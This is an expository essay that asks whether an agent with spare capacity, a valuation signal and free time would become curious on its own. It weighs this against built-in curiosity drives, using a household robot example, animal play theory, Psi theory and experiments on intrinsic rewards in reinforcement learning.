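# Would an agent with spare capacity and no task become curious on its own?

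## The proposal and the ideas needed to judge it

Curiosity is the motive to find things out. Rats, octopuses and human infants all explore even when exploring brings them no food or shelter, and psychologists have disagreed since the 1950s about why. In the early 1990s, some computer scientists joined the argument when they began writing programs that sought out surprising or learnable things. General curiosity, the motive to seek knowledge across many subjects without a present use for it, is the hardest kind to explain. A retired accountant who takes up beetles and then Byzantine coinage has no obvious reason to do so, unlike a hungry rat searching a maze.

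One possible source of general curiosity is surplus. An agent (anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, whether animal, person or machine) may have more memory than its work needs, some way of valuing what it meets, and time when nothing presses on it. Perhaps that is all it takes. No founding text for this idea has come to light, so the statement below is a reconstruction and belongs to no particular author:

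> An agent will start choosing a wide range of things to learn about if it can store and distinguish more than its present tasks use, has an internal signal that marks what it meets as better or worse, and is free of pressing demands.

*Representational capacity* is how much a system can store and distinguish, and *spare capacity* is the part its current tasks don't use. *Valuation* is any internal signal that marks states or events as better or worse, from a number in a computer to an animal's fear. A *task drive* is a pressing demand, such as hunger or an assigned job, that determines what the agent does now. *Self-directed learning* is learning in which the agent chooses the subject, regardless of where the signal guiding that choice comes from.

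The proposal is that the three ingredients are sufficient for curiosity, not that they are necessary, so a curious animal with a tiny memory would not count against it. An agent that had all three and did nothing would count against it. So would an agent that did nothing until an engineer added something else, such as a bonus for novelty, however curious it then became. The outcome also has two parts, self-directed learning and generality, and an agent could show one without the other. For example, a machine that spent all its free time studying the contents of one drawer would be directing its own learning, but that learning would not be general.

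Suppose a household robot has folded the laundry and emptied the dishwasher by two in the afternoon. Nobody will need it until six, and half its memory is empty. If the proposal is right and the robot has a suitable valuation, it will start to investigate things like what the piano pedals do, why the cellar is damp, and which birds come to the feeder. The alternative is that it stands by its charger until six.

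### How a robot learns to fold laundry

Robots of roughly this kind exist. *π∗0.6* (2025), a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes a model that folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a home new to it and, in another trial, made espresso from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m. The model learned partly from human demonstrations and partly by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score.

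In reinforcement learning an agent receives an observation, performs an action, and gets back a number, the *reward*. Then the cycle repeats. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's *policy*, written π. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the total reward it can expect over an attempt of T steps:

J(π) = E[r(0) + r(1) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and E means the average over everything that might happen. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in the technical paper on *π∗0.6*, used a simple reward. Each step scores −1, except that the final step scores 0 if a person judges the job a success, and failure brings a large penalty. A shirt that takes 300 steps to fold properly scores −300, and one that takes 200 steps scores −200, so training favours speed as well as neatness.

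Reward applies to a single moment, while *value* is the total reward an agent can expect from a given situation onward. With the scoring above, a robot 50 steps from a successful fold has a value of about −50. (The team rescales these numbers, which changes nothing important.) Value helps identify mistakes whose effects appear later. If the robot grips the espresso machine's portafilter, the handled basket for the coffee, at a bad angle, the failure shows up only when the basket won't go in. But if a second network has learned to predict value, its prediction can drop at the moment of the bad grip. The team uses such rises and drops to label actions as good or bad before training the policy on them.

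For any of this to work, the agent must sometimes do something other than what has scored best so far, or it would never discover anything better. Researchers call this *exploration*. Amin and colleagues rely on random variation in the policy and on people taking over the controls, a method they describe as naive.

*Training* also differs from *deployment*. Training changes the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to its inputs. During deployment, the parameters stay fixed, so the robot's experiences can change them only through later retraining. Amin and colleagues let the robot work, collect a batch of experience, retrain the network on it, and deploy the new version. Retraining takes an average of about 200 hours of computing on one high-end chip.

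### Finding the three ingredients in the machine

Freedom from task drives is the easiest to identify. The robot's policy takes a goal in words as one of its inputs, and when the chores are done, nobody supplies one. Newer models can handle a wider range of goals. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), for example, can carry out commands for tasks that were not in its training data, but the robot still needs a command to start. An animal's task drives are less clear-cut, since hunger and cold arise without anyone giving a command.

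The valuation condition is harder to meet. The laundry robot has reward only during an attempt at a task. Once the laundry is folded, no attempt is under way, so neither lifting the piano lid nor standing still receives a score. The deployed robot doesn't use the value network either; it runs with a fixed input set to produce good actions. Removing the task from this robot also removes the valuation, so it no longer meets the proposal's conditions, and standing by its charger all afternoon wouldn't refute the proposal.

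The proposal requires an agent that keeps valuing some states over others after its work stops. Animals seem to do this. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Barto and Chentanez (2005) warn against equating the learning agent of reinforcement learning theory with a whole animal or robot. An animal's reward signals come from processes in its own brain. These processes monitor its body as well as the outside world, so a well-fed rat can still be frightened or comfortable.

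An engineer could give the robot something comparable, perhaps a standing signal that registers damage, untidiness and the approval of the people in the house. But if the signal rewards the robot for learning, the engineer has built curiosity in, and the proposal is no longer distinct from one of its rivals. A fair test therefore needs a signal based only on things other than learning.

Spare capacity can mean room in the trained parameters or room in a memory that the agent writes as it runs, and the two are easy to confuse. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of the second, using a robot built on a model from the same family as the laundry robot's. The robot keeps a video memory of the last several seconds and a note in plain English about anything older. One part of the system reads the current camera image, the goal and the old note, then produces the next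 subtask and a new note. For example, after the robot picks up a bowl, the system adds that to a note about having put a plate away. With these memories, the robot can do jobs that take up to fifteen minutes, such as cleaning a kitchen.

The notes are "half-empty" if there is room to write more. The term is less clear for the parameters, because after training every parameter holds some number and no part of the network is visibly blank. Spare capacity there has to mean that the network could learn more without getting worse at what it already does. The robot can write a note at once, but its parameters don't change until the next retraining, so whatever it learned about the cellar between two and six would have to be stored in the notes.

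A robot could have an enormous notebook and still leave nearly all of it blank if it has learned to write down only what its current job requires. Torne and colleagues produced their training examples by asking a language model to summarise each job so far, keeping only what the rest of the job would need. For example, a light green bowl, a dark blue one and a bright yellow one are shortened to "three bowls".

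The proposal may also have cause and effect the wrong way round. In *Artificial Agency Program* (2026), a research agenda for curious machines, an agent can be curious only about patterns it can in some sense detect, model or act on. When a lack of memory or computing power holds back its learning, curiosity gives it a reason to get more. On this account, capacity limits what an agent can be curious about, but the curiosity comes from the value the agent places on *learning progress*, the rate at which its predictions of something are improving. The proposal needs the stronger claim that spare capacity helps to produce curiosity.

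### Intrinsic and terminal

*Extrinsic reward* is reward for results in the world, such as food, points or a folded shirt. *Intrinsic reward* is reward computed from the agent's own knowledge or learning, such as surprise or improved prediction. Both kinds can come from inside the agent. In Singh, Barto and Chentanez's account, the reward for eating is also produced inside the animal's head, but it is extrinsic by this definition because it rewards getting food.

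A separate distinction is between wanting something for its own sake (*terminal*) and wanting it for what it leads to (*instrumental*). A robot that checks a cupboard because a guest needs a glass is checking it instrumentally. If an engineer adds an intrinsic reward for better predictions, looking in the cupboard is rewarded directly, even if no one needs a glass, so for the robot's policy the looking is an end in itself. The engineer may have added that reward purely to get better housework. The same act can therefore be terminal for the machine and instrumental for its maker, which causes a good deal of confusion about machine curiosity.

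General curiosity, as defined above, can be instrumental or non-instrumental. A robot that memorises what is in every cupboard in case someone asks for the fish kettle next month has no use for the knowledge now, but its reason is still instrumental.

### Three things called curiosity

*A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* (Nate Soares, 2023) responds to the argument that an AI must be curious just as humans are, because nothing can learn without curiosity. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, thinks people who argue this are conflating three meanings of curiosity: a set of useful behaviours, a drive that evolution used to produce those behaviours in humans, and something people care about for its own sake. The proposal makes a different claim about the robot depending on which meaning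 is used.

At a minimum, the proposal means that the idle robot will behave like a curious person. It will detect that the cellar is damper than expected and keep returning to the question until it has an explanation. Anyone with a camera in the house could check this.

If the proposal is a claim about a drive, it means that something inside the robot comes to push it toward the unfamiliar, even when it has nothing to gain. Camera footage of the robot exploring wouldn't establish this. One would have to examine the robot's workings, or test whether it still explores when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. Natural selection built the human drive over a very long time, because animals with it did better. The proposal has to explain how a drive could form in a robot that nobody selected or trained to have one.

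The strongest reading is that the robot will come to value knowledge for its own sake. It would give up something else it valued to find out about the damp, and it would keep this trait if it could edit itself. Soares holds that we can't infer that the robot values knowledge this way from its behaviour, however useful that behaviour is, for reasons covered under the case for curiosity as a means.

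*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), divides human curiosity into the impulse to investigate, the enjoyment of investigating, and the endorsement of that enjoyment as a good thing. Someone who can't stop reading about celebrity divorces may have the impulse and the enjoyment but be rather ashamed of them. So when a robot opens every cupboard in the house, its behaviour alone doesn't show whether it has any of the three.

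### Whether it would explore, and for whom

People who ask whether an idle machine would become curious are often asking both whether it would explore at all and whose goals the exploring would serve. Suppose the robot does spend its afternoons studying the cellar and the birds, because its manufacturer installed a novelty bonus. Its learning is self-directed, since it picks its own subjects. Whether the goal behind that learning belongs to the robot or the manufacturer is still an open question, and watching the robot explore won't settle it. A robot could also have goals that were entirely its own and no interest in exploring.

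There are three competing answers to the question about exploring. According to the proposal, spare capacity, valuation and free time are enough. A second view is that they are not, and that a designer or natural selection has to build curiosity in as a drive. A third, which the writer Gwern Branwen argues for in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, is that agents learn to be curious only if it helps them earn reward. A fourth answer, about whose goals are at work, is that any goals the machine came to pursue in its free time would still be its designer's.

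## The case that surplus gives rise to curiosity

The best argument for the proposal starts from what the household robot does with observations that are useless for its task. Suppose it goes down to the cellar for a mop, and its camera picks up a dark patch on the wall.

A robot would have to discard the patch if it had barely enough memory for its chores, or if it had learned to record only what its current job requires. A robot with spare memory and no such filter can keep the patch, along with the pattern of the floor tiles and the time the neighbour's dog barks.

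The robot then evaluates what it has noticed. Suppose its standing signal covers damage, untidiness and approval. The patch scores as slightly bad because it looks like damage. The birds at the feeder score as slightly good because a child laughed the last time the robot pointed one out. The tiles score as neither good nor bad.

As long as there is laundry to fold, these small scores make no difference. Suppose folding is worth 100 to the robot, seeing to the damp 2, watching the feeder 1, and standing by the charger 0. If the robot picks the option with the highest score, it will fold shirts all morning, and would do so even if the damp were worth 50. At two o'clock, when the laundry is done, seeing to the damp has the highest remaining score, so the robot does that. This is the most secure part of the argument, since it requires only that the agent act on its strongest preference.

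The robot's interests broaden as it reuses what it learns. In the cellar it finds that the patch grows after rain. Weather meant nothing to it before but now bears on something it values, and an interest in weather can lead it to the gutters, the smell in the linen cupboard and the days when the birds come early. With enough free time, it may develop a range of interests rather like that of the accountant with the beetles and the Byzantine coins.

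The argument is attractive because this robot would become curious without anyone having given it a wish to know things. Its curiosity would come from equipment it has for other reasons.

### Surplus energy

The idea that surplus makes an animal active is more than two centuries old, although the early versions are about play rather than curiosity, and energy rather than memory. In the last of his letters *On the Aesthetic Education of Man* (1795), the poet Friedrich Schiller describes a lion that is neither hungry nor under attack and uses its idle energy to fill the desert with roaring. He writes that an animal works when a lack of something drives it and plays when an excess of strength does. He sees something similar in a tree that grows more roots and leaves than its species needs to survive, and in a human imagination that drifts from image to image for no purpose.

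The drifting imagination is the closest of these to idle curiosity, but Schiller thinks it proves only that a person is free of outside constraint. The imagination has to make a leap to give something a form, because "quite a new force enters into action here". So even he didn't expect surplus alone to produce the higher uses of leisure.

Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher, gave the idea a physiological explanation in his *Principles of Psychology*. Karl Groos quotes him at length in *The Play of Animals* (1898) before criticising him in detail. In Spencer's account, simple animals spend all their strength on food, escape, shelter and offspring. Better-equipped animals eat better and have some strength left over. They also have more faculties than they can use at once, so some are always resting. The cells of a rested faculty build up an "excessive readiness to decompose and discharge",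 and if no real occasion to use the faculty arises, the animal plays by imitating the activity.

Those resting faculties matter more to the proposal than the leftover vigour does. They are a kind of spare capacity, something the animal can do that its circumstances don't currently call for. But Spencer also needed a way to get from idle to active, and he used pressure: the longer a faculty rests, the more easily it goes off. Nothing of the kind happens to an empty notebook. The robot's blank pages are as blank at six o'clock as they were at two, and they don't push it toward the cellar. (Unused parameters in a trained network might conceivably behave differently, which is a matter for experiments described later.)

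### Groos and the tired puppies

Spencer says that animals at play imitate serious activities they are used to. Groos's first objection is that young animals play before they have done anything serious. An antelope practises leaping at six weeks, and a nestling tries its wings before it has ever flown. This is a good objection to Spencer, but it doesn't apply to the proposal, which doesn't include the claim that an idle agent repeats its work.

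Groos's next examples are of animals with no surplus energy. Two young dogs race about a garden until they collapse, panting. One gets up, sniffs at the other and makes a half-hearted grab for its leg, and within minutes they are racing around again. A kitten dozing on the floor leaps up when a ball rolls past. Groos concludes that surplus energy favours play but isn't necessary for it. This is also consistent with the proposal, which doesn't require surplus.

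Groos's point about direction does weaken the case. An overflow of energy explains why an animal is ready to do something, but not why each species has its own way of playing, which Groos thinks only inherited instinct can explain. Similarly, a surplus might explain why the robot becomes active at two o'clock without explaining why it starts finding things out rather than polishing the taps for four hours. In a footnote in the same chapter, Groos attributes even the pacing and gnawing of caged animals to thwarted instinct, though it looks like a clear case of overflow.

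A defender of the proposal can answer, as Spencer could not, that valuation supplies the direction. This is a fair reply, but whether the agent becomes curious then depends on what the valuation favours.

Groos also objected that the surplus theory makes play an accident. He thought play was far too useful for that, since it trains the young for adult life, and concluded that natural selection must have shaped it. If curiosity is as useful as play, the same reasoning favours the view that selection built it in as a drive. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who says curiosity needed no shaping, though the argument isn't decisive, because a by-product can turn out to be useful.

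### From surplus energy to surplus resources

The modern version of the theory came out of work on reptiles, which hardly seemed to play. Burghardt (2010), in *The Comparative Reach of Play and Brain*, gives three reasons. Most reptiles get no parental care, so the young must feed and protect themselves from the start. Their metabolic rate averages about a tenth of a typical mammal's, and they have a smaller range of movements to use in play.

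His *surplus resource theory* generalises from this. Play is more likely when an animal is healthy, has a suitable diet, is capable of sustained exertion, and has safety and spare time, which parents often provide. Species with many instinctive behaviours and ample "motivational and emotional resources" seem to play in more complex ways. Weather, predators and the supply of playmates also matter. Spencer explained play almost entirely by surplus energy, but in this theory energy is only one of many factors, and motives are among the others. The theory therefore doesn't support the idea that any brain with spare time will start to play.

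Some reptiles do play. Burghardt describes a young Komodo dragon at the National Zoo in Washington that investigated old shoes, boxes and drink cans, played tug-of-war with a favourite keeper and pulled notebooks out of the keeper's pocket. At the same zoo, a large turtle banged a basketball around its tank for many years. The zoo gave both animals food and safety. The dragon's behaviour seems to support the proposal that surplus gives rise to curiosity, but the turtle, which also had free time, kept to one activity.

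This evidence about play may not carry over to curiosity, for two reasons. Burghardt counts behaviour as play only if it isn't fully functional, is voluntary or rewarding, differs in form or timing from the serious version, recurs without being rigid, and begins when the animal is fed, healthy and relaxed. First, an animal could meet all these criteria without learning anything. Second, the last criterion makes it partly true by definition that animals play when their needs are met, so this observation is weak evidence that meeting their needs made them play.

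Timescale is another difficulty. Burghardt suggests that play may have begun as a side effect of boredom or excess energy, with no benefit to the animal, and that selection later made some of it useful. He also thinks bodily play may have led to playing with ideas. In that case, surplus would have led to something like curiosity, but over many generations, and the robot has only until six.

Auerbach, Kanarek and Burghardt (2015), in *To play or not to play?*, simulated the beginning of that history. Their animals foraged when hungry and otherwise rested. The researchers introduced a mutation that made some animals play when they weren't hungry. Play burned energy, raised the risk of death and brought no direct benefit. With ample food, the mutation spread through the whole population, and the animals ended up playing for roughly a tenth of their free time. The players got hungry sooner, foraged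 more and left less for the others. When the researchers made play improve foraging, the mutation spread faster, but the players then exhausted the food supply and died out.

In this model, a well-fed animal without the mutation rested, however much food there was. The modellers introduced the disposition to play, and the surplus allowed it to spread.

The play literature gives more support to the claim that learning widens. In his foreword to Burghardt's *The Genesis of Animal Play* (2006), the play theorist Brian Sutton-Smith writes that play "both originates from and creates surplus resources", which the animal may use on later occasions. The robot needs this kind of feedback loop to get from the damp to the gutters. But this is a remark in a foreword, and it concerns animals that already play.

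### Idle minds and empty memories

Two informal pieces come close to stating the proposal. One is Venkatesh Rao's 2013 essay *The Dead-Curious Cat and the Joyless Immortal*, published on Ribbonfarm. Rao starts from the premise that curiosity isn't a basic biological drive and must derive from something else. He says it requires surplus energy, because curious creatures burn energy restlessly. He suggests defining idleness as having more energy than one's immediate ends require, and thinks that people in this state tend to spend the excess: "Saving is a learned behavior, waste is natural." For example, he says, an engineer who automates a tedious job will generally use the time saved to invent new complications.

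Rao's account matches the proposal, with energy in place of memory, until he has to explain why people use the surplus to explore. His explanation is joy, a pleasure people take in uncertainty itself. He also describes boredom as partly "natural curiosity curbed", which means the curiosity must come first. And he suspects that in most people curiosity is too weak to make much difference. If he is right, the proposal has many counterexamples, since most people have a human brain, human emotions and some free time. A defender would have to say that their free time isn't really free, which is sometimes true.

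The other piece is about memory. Bitking (2019) offers a "half-baked idea" for a curiosity reward in a post on the forum of Numenta, a company that bases its AI research on the neocortex. The agent has some sort of "mental space" and a need to fill or extend it with items "orthogonal to the current contents", which roughly means unlike what is already there. Storing facts about the surroundings would also make the agent's other control systems smarter.

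Empty memory draws this agent toward new things only because of the need, which Bitking presents as a reward function for someone to build. That need is a built-in drive for novelty, so the post belongs with the proposal's main rival, even though it resembles the proposal.

### Psi theory

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner spent decades on Psi theory, a much more detailed account of how memory, emotion and drives fit together. In *PSI*, Dörner and Güss (2013) describe the theory as a computational architecture of human psychology, which means it is specific enough to run as a program.

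A Psi agent has a small, fixed set of needs. *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* (2022), which uses Psi agents in a simulation, compares each need to a leaking storage tank with a target level. When the tank falls below that level, the agent acts to restore it. The agent remembers which situations and actions have refilled which tanks, and its goals come from these memories. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) explains that in MicroPsi, a later system built on Psi theory, a motive consists of an urge, a goal learned in this way and a plan for reaching it. Needs also affect emotion, since rising needs raise the agent's arousal and make its thinking coarser.

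Several needs are usually active together. Güss, Burger and Dörner (2017), in *The Role of Motivation in Complex Problem Solving*, explain that the winner depends on both the strength of the need and the estimated chance of satisfying it:

strength of motive = strength of need × expected chance of success

Using invented numbers, suppose the robot runs on Psi theory and its battery is low. Its need for energy is 0.8 and its chance of reaching the charger is 0.9. Multiplying them gives a motive of 0.72. Its unease about the unexplained damp is 0.3 and its chance of explaining it is 0.5, which gives 0.15, so it goes to the charger. Once the battery is nearly full, the need for energy falls to 0.1 and the motive to recharge falls to 0.09, so the robot investigates the damp. This matches the proposal that weak preferences take over when no need is urgent.

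But the robot goes to the cellar only because unexplained damp bothers it, and in Psi theory that is a need in its own right. Güss and colleagues list five needs: the existential needs (hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain), sexuality, affiliation with others, certainty and competence. Certainty is the need for a predictable world, and competence is the need to be able to master it. They illustrate both with a volunteer who was thinking aloud while commanding fire crews in a computer simulation. Before any fires had spread, the volunteer was trying to work out how the helicopters picked up water. Without the needs for certainty and competence, the robot would lose the 0.15 motive, and the strongest one left, at 0.09, would send it back to top up its battery.

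The size of the leak matters too. *Group Cohesion* describes an agent with a large leak in its competence tank as the "adventurous type", which seeks out challenges for the sake of overcoming them. Of two agents with the same memory and the same free time, the one with the larger leak would explore more often. The leak also creates a need even when nothing happens. In Schiller's terms, such an agent is working when it explores, because a lack of something drives it.

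None of this proves that the cognitive drives are necessary. Dörner was trying to model people, who plainly dislike confusion, so he had no particular reason to test the model without a need for certainty. Still, Psi theory is the fullest attempt to combine the proposal's ingredients, and its designer built the curiosity in deliberately. Researchers still draw on this family of models. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026), for example, cites both MicroPsi and work that adapts Dörner's theory for other systems.

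### Where the liking for novelty gets in

The argument about the damp patch seemed to manage without any such drive. There are two places where it doesn't.

The smaller gap is between valuing something and wanting to understand it. The robot's signal marks damp as bad. The robot could respond by investigating, but it could also tell a person, put down a bucket, or stop going into the cellar. Staying out of the cellar would improve its score at once.

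The larger gap is in the claim that the robot's interests would widen. Suppose someone repairs the wall. The feeder is now the best option, with a value of 1 against 0 for the charger, so the robot watches birds. The feeder remains the best option every day after that. Learning about rain made the robot notice the gutters, but it didn't make them attractive. For the robot to move on, either the birds must lose some of their value as it gets to know them, or unfamiliar things must gain some. A value that falls as the agent masters its subject is a liking for novelty or for learning progress, even if the engineer calls it something else. Without such a liking, the argument shows only that the agent would keep returning to one activity, like the turtle with its basketball.

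A defender might say that this is only satiation, which is different from curiosity. The tenth biscuit is less enjoyable than the first, and if every repeated pleasure fades for a while, the robot will leave the feeder without any special taste for the new. This is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't explain why the robot would explore. If its pleasures fade and recover, it can rotate between the feeder and the piano for years. To try the attic, it must expect something from a place it has never been. Perhaps it would, if most new things had turned out well so far and it generalised from them. The proposal would then hold only for agents whose surprises had mostly been good.

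An engineer could also make the robot's valuation more like an animal's by adding surprise, interest and unease at the unfamiliar. The robot would then very likely explore. But those emotions already respond to what the robot doesn't know, so the engineer would again have built the curiosity in.

The best available answer is that any agent with rich enough values will have reason to learn some things, even if it doesn't value learning for its own sake. A robot that cares about damage anywhere in the house, this year or next, has a reason to understand gutters, wiring and moths. If it also cares what people think of it, it has a reason to learn about almost any subject that could come up in conversation. These broad, long-term concerns give it reasons to learn widely, and because it has no present use for most of the knowledge, this counts as general curiosity.

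This may well be right, but the defender then has to assume that the robot can judge that finding out now will help later, an ability missing from the proposal's list of ingredients. With a large memory and spare time, the robot gives up little by learning, but it learns because it expects the knowledge to be useful, which is one of the rival views.

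## Curiosity as a drive that must be built in

One view is that an agent explores without an immediate purpose only if something in its reward favours exploring. An engineer who wants a robot to leave the bird feeder and try the attic can therefore reward it for going somewhere new.

The claim is nearly true by definition if "reward" means whatever would make sense of an agent's choices, because any agent that explores would then have a reward for exploring. It becomes a real rival to the proposal when "reward" means a specific signal within the agent, calculated from what it knows or is learning, that a designer or natural selection connected to its choices before it began to explore. The proposal predicts that some agents without such a signal will still explore widely.

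The main argument for a built-in drive is that if an agent wants knowledge for its own sake, that preference must have come from somewhere. Without it, the agent investigates only when doing so serves another goal. Suppose a robot lifts a piano lid because knowing what the pedals do will help it please a visitor. In a house without visitors, it would leave the piano alone.

### Adding a reward for knowledge

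The usual method is a sum:

total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

The weight β sets how much knowledge counts relative to everything else. Suppose a first visit to the attic earns an intrinsic reward of 30 and β is 0.1, so the visit adds 3 to the total. The robot still folds laundry when there is some to fold, but at two o'clock the attic ranks just above the damp, which is worth 2. The attic's intrinsic reward falls as it becomes familiar, and by the end of the week the robot has gone back to the birds or found somewhere newer.

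The proposal predicts the same timetable, so a robot that becomes curious at two o'clock is not evidence for either view. Setting β to zero would distinguish the two views. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar check for agents built on language models. The experimenter offers actions that serve the task about equally well, sees whether the agent prefers the more informative one, and then removes the intrinsic signal to see whether the preference disappears. If the proposal is right, some agents should keep exploring after the signal is removed.

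In animals, β doesn't seem to be small. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which monkeys gave up juice for information about future rewards, and people risked an electric shock to learn how a magic trick worked. A weak preference that affected behavior only in idle moments wouldn't have outweighed the juice. These results suggest that animals value information enough to give up some food or safety for it, though they don't refute the proposal, which is about what is sufficient for curiosity.

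### Static, a test card and a dance

The sum leaves open how to calculate the intrinsic reward. In Schmidhuber's early version it was prediction error. The agent predicts what it will observe and earns more the more wrong it is:

intrinsic reward = e(n)

Here e(n) is the error on the nth encounter with something. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara, 2026) calls rewarding the unpredictable a straightforward approach, and compares the aim to how a cat explores a new house, spending its time on the parts it doesn't yet understand.

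A later version rewards learning progress, which is the fall in the error:

intrinsic reward = e(n − 1) − e(n)

Suppose the robot finds a television with three channels in the attic. One shows static, in which every pixel is black or white at random. Another shows a test card that never changes, and the third shows a cartoon figure repeating the same dance. The robot predicts the pixels before each viewing. The table shows the percentage of pixels it gets wrong, with the improvement since the previous viewing in brackets. The numbers are invented.

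| Viewing | Static | Test card | Dance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 (0) | 0 (50) | 40 (10) |
| 3 | 50 (0) | 0 (0) | 28 (12) |
| 4 | 50 (0) | 0 (0) | 16 (12) |
| 5 | 50 (0) | 0 (0) | 6 (10) |
| 6 | 50 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (6) |
| 7 | 50 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

If prediction error is the reward, the robot earns 50 the first time it watches each channel. The second time, it earns 50 again for the static, 40 for the dance and nothing for the test card. It therefore goes back to the static, which earns it 50 every time, and never learns the dance.

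If learning progress is the reward, the robot needs two viewings of each channel before it can compare them. The test card leads at first, with 50, but earns nothing on the third viewing. The static has earned nothing. The dance earns 12, 12, 10 and 6 on its next four viewings and then nothing. All three channels are now worth zero, so the robot would earn more from anything else in the attic that it can learn about.

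Researchers call the first robot's trouble the noisy-TV problem. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) says that an agent seeking prediction error keeps returning to noise even after it has learned everything there is to learn. Bhaskara tests for this by comparing seven exploration methods on a 30-by-30 grid, half of it learnable and half pure noise. Schmidhuber wrote about the problem in 1991, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still treats it as unsolved.

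It remains open partly because learning progress is hard to measure. The table makes the method look more reliable than it is, because real static wouldn't produce an error of exactly 50 every time. On a screen of only 100 pixels, chance would typically move the error by about seven points from one viewing to the next. That is more than half of the dance's best gain, so the robot could easily mistake a lucky run for learning. Averaging over many viewings helps, but then the robot is slow to notice when it has stopped learning.

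There are several ways to get a steadier estimate of learning progress. The roboticist Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and his colleagues divided the robot's possible sensations and movements into regions and tracked how fast prediction error was falling in each. The method in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* trains a second model to track how the first model's errors change. But sometimes rewarding prediction error itself, which is simpler, works better. Amayuelas and colleagues describe WorldLLM, a system in which a language model revises written hypotheses about its surroundings. Prediction error worked best there, and learning progress did worse because it was hard to estimate.

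Schmidhuber's most general version rewards *compression progress*. A model that predicts well can also store its observations in less space, since an event to which it gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits to record. The reward is the space saved when the model improves:

intrinsic reward = bits needed for the history under the old model − bits needed under the new model

A thousand pixels of static take 1,000 bits to record, however long the robot studies them. A thousand pixels of the dance take the same at first, but only about 469 bits once the robot can predict each pixel correctly 90 per cent of the time, so it earns a reward of 531. Because the calculation covers its whole history, the robot can also earn reward by making sense of something it saw long ago. If it works out that rain explains the damp patch, the smell in the linen cupboard and the early birds, all three records get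 shorter.

### Experiments that change the reward

Gruaz and colleagues compared six intrinsic rewards in simulated worlds of 100 locations, arranged as rooms and corridors. Some worlds had a room that was easy to fall into and hard to leave, some had a room with exits to everywhere, and some had a room where actions had random results. There were five kinds of world, with 50 examples of each, and the agents took 2,000 steps. All of them learned in the same way, by counting where each action led:

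estimated probability = (times the action led there + 1/100) ÷ (times tried + 1)

If an action always leads to the same place, the agent's estimate of that outcome's probability therefore rises from 0.01 to 0.505 after one try and 0.67 after two. *Information gain*, one of the six rewards, is the size of this revision, so it shrinks as the estimate settles. *Surprise* is higher when the agent thought the outcome was less likely. The television problem appears again in this fuller simulation. In the random room the estimates eventually settle, but the outcomes stay surprising, and agents seeking surprise tended to stay there after they had learned enough about the rest of the world.

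The best reward depended on the world and on how success was measured. Across another 135 kinds of world, information gain was best on average for discovering new places and building an accurate model. *Novelty*, a reward for visiting rarely seen places, was best for covering the world evenly. An equal mixture of the two came close to the best result on every measure.

The result that is hardest for the proposal to explain involves *empowerment*, a reward for being in places that offer many options with predictable outcomes. Agents seeking it explored poorly in every kind of world and mostly stayed where they had already been, because they couldn't predict what would happen in unfamiliar places. Yet they came close to meeting the three conditions: they had room to store the whole map, they had a signal that marked places as better or worse, and no other task competed for their time. A defender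 could object that the worlds were tiny and the valuation was narrow compared with an animal's, but the result is still hard to reconcile with a version of the proposal in which any valuation will do.

Yu, Chang and Kanai (2019), in *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, examined the components of a curiosity reward one at a time. Their agent moved around a square in which one point pulled it in and others pushed it away. It had no outside reward and had to learn to predict the effects of its own movements. One model predicted the next position from the current one and the chosen action, while a second made the same prediction without the action. A situation was interesting while the second model predicted badly, and became boring as its predictions approached the first model's. The agent earned reward for this improvement, so it had to keep finding situations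 that weren't yet boring.

Yu and colleagues ran each variant 128 times. The agents gathered experience for 30,000 steps, then trained on it for another 30,000 without moving. Another model learned from evenly sampled data and didn't have to explore. Its score is the best one could expect.

| What guided the agent | Final prediction error |
|---|---|
| Evenly sampled data, no exploring | 0.84% |
| Boredom | 1.24% |
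| Learning progress | 1.29% |
| Rewards copied from the boredom agents' runs | 1.30% |
| Random rewards | 1.63% |
| Random movement | 22.15% |

The advantage of boredom over learning progress is statistically solid (p = 0.00006) but very small. Agents that moved at random stayed trapped at the point that pulled them in and did far worse than all the others. That gap is weaker evidence for a built-in drive than it appears, because agents with random rewards also finished much closer to the curious agents than to the random movers, even though their reward had nothing to do with knowledge. They did tend to get stuck, and their results varied much more from run to run. So in this small world, continually shifting the agent's habits was enough to produce most of the improvement, and tying the reward to learning made exploration better and more reliable. The world also contained no noise, so the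 experiment didn't test how agents driven by boredom would respond to the television.

All these rewards produce a rather diffuse interest in whatever is new or learnable. People also get curious about one particular thing. Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, use the example of a reader who can't put a novel down, finishes it, and goes straight back to the bookshop for a different one. From research on people and animals they draw five properties of this kind of curiosity:

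- It is directed at a known unknown, such as how the dark fluid got on the wall.
- It stops when the learner finds the answer.
- The learner chooses to enter situations that provoke it.
- It is temporary.
- Over the long run, what the learner finds out adds up.

Their demonstration agent lived in a simple grid with no resets. Certain places made it curious and gave it a target to find elsewhere. It headed directly for the target and came to prefer the places that had made it curious, much as the reader comes to like the bookshop. The team then removed the properties one at a time to see how the behaviour changed. The agent shows how much a designer may have to specify. Even in a toy grid, it took several mechanisms working together to produce an interest that aims at a question, ends with the answer and makes the agent more inclined to seek new questions.

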